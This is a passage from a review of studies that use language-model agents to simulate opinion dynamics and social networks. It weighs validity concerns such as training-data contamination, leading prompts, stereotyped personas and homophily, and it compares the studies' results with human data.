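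The participants' own opinions did not clearly change. The largest average shift was 0.41 points against basic income, among the roughly 20 people who saw polarised agents and a feed that was mostly opposed. In the other five groups, the average shift was at most 0.10. The overall effect of polarised discussion had a p-value of 0.065, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A related paper, *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025), also with 122 participants, reports that the climate of a discussion influences opinion change. Because the first result was so close to the threshold, a larger sample would be more useful than choosing between the two.

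People also commented less among polarised agents, averaging 0.28 comments compared with 0.77 among moderate ones. In most classical models, agents speak equally often whatever the tone of the debate. If moderate people fall silent in a hostile discussion, those who remain will look more extreme even if nobody has changed their mind.

### Validity objections and replies

Many simulations are never compared with human data. Berjawi and colleagues cite a review by Larooij and Törnberg, which found that researchers often rely on their own impression of whether the agents are believable. Even when a simulation matches human data, it may do so for reasons other than modelling people realistically.

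The language model may have learned the outcome in training. Mistral-7B was released more than two years after the 2020 election, and its training text probably described how that debate went. According to the paper, its simulated averages followed irregular swings that real users made in response to news, although the simulation received no news after the cut-off. It is hard to see how the model could do this from the earlier posts alone. The researchers also calculated tie strengths from the whole period, including the part they were trying to predict, although the classical models had the same advantage. A fairer test would use events after the model's training ended.

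Social science in the training data could have a similar effect. A model trained on textbooks that describe how people befriend similar others might choose a similar candidate for that reason. Papachristou and Yuan generated new candidates for their survey, which rules out memorised answers but not memorised theory. This may not matter to someone who only wants realistic networks, but it matters a great deal if the simulation is supposed to be independent evidence for the theory.

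Prompts can also give away the expected result or require it. The Italian agents' prompts listed their party's principles and included the instruction that each tweet "must strictly reflect your character's beliefs", which makes agreement within parties likely. Gu and colleagues address this kind of concern by giving every model the same short prompt, so that differences between models are not due to wording, but the shared prompt can still bias all of them. Prompt wording is often only in an appendix, so *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a paper on the validity of simulated societies, instructs those who code published simulations to include appendices and figures.

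Personas may be stereotypes. In the Italian simulation, all supporters of a party started with its official position, although real parties contain people who disagree. Groups that started from the same position then followed identical paths. Basing agents on individual users instead of party labels might help, since accuracy fell sharply when Berjawi and colleagues removed personal attributes.

The evidence that agents overstate homophily is mixed, and the strength of their homophily varies widely between models. On a Facebook network from Caltech, when two candidates differed only in that one was twice as similar, GPT-3.5 was about 1.6 times as likely to choose the more similar one, and Llama 3 70B was 5.4 times as likely. But agents can also be less segregated than people, as on Chirper.ai. In Gu and colleagues' vaccine simulation, which used GPT-4o mini, the main communities drifted closer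 together while the real ones stayed apart.

Composta and colleagues attribute their weak correlations to the short run and unrealistic starting networks, and argue that the method itself has not failed. This is reasonable, since agents hardly ever unfollowed anyone in 21 days, but the method still hasn't been shown to work on that data. None of these comparisons includes a current frontier model, which might simulate people better or might only score higher because more of the answers were in its training data.

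### Final pattern, path and response

A simulation can match people in three increasingly demanding ways. It can end in the same pattern, follow the same path over time, or respond the same way when someone intervenes.

The final pattern is the weakest evidence because very different agents can produce it. *Agent-based Modeling* mixed Friedkin–Johnsen agents and language-model agents in nine proportions, with starting opinions taken from Reddit comments on guns and abortion. Every agent connected to the five others whose opinions were closest to its own starting view, and this rewiring rule produced echo chambers in every mixture. The language-model populations were less polarised, largely because their agents gave up their starting positions. Checking only for echo chambers would have missed this difference. The same caution applies to Wang's finding that language-model agents track observed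 polarisation more closely than classical models.

| Study | Final pattern | Path over time | Response to an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Mostly closer than the equations | Individual changes mostly wrong | No human comparison |
| Papachristou and Yuan | Similar single choices | Not tested | Not tested |
| Composta and colleagues | Weak match, best within parties | Compared only with an equation | Not tested |
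| Berjawi and colleagues | Closer than the equations, with doubtful baselines | Closer for sentiment, same doubts | Not tested |
| 122-person study | Not tested | Not tested | Measured in people, not predicted by agents |

When Gu and colleagues added negative news about vaccines to their simulation, the average opinion became more favourable, which they attribute to the pro-vaccine majority speaking up. A language model already biased in favour of vaccines would have much the same effect, and there were no human data to distinguish the two explanations. Recommending friends of friends increased "stance polarisation", but they defined this as the difference between the shares for and against, which is greatest when everyone is on the same side.

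Experiments with a known human result would make a better test. Researchers could replace the 122 participants with language-model agents and check whether the agents comment less among polarised opponents while hardly changing their opinions, as the participants did. They could also simulate the 2020 Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, provided the agents' training data and prompts did not include its published null result. The classical equations should be tested the same way.
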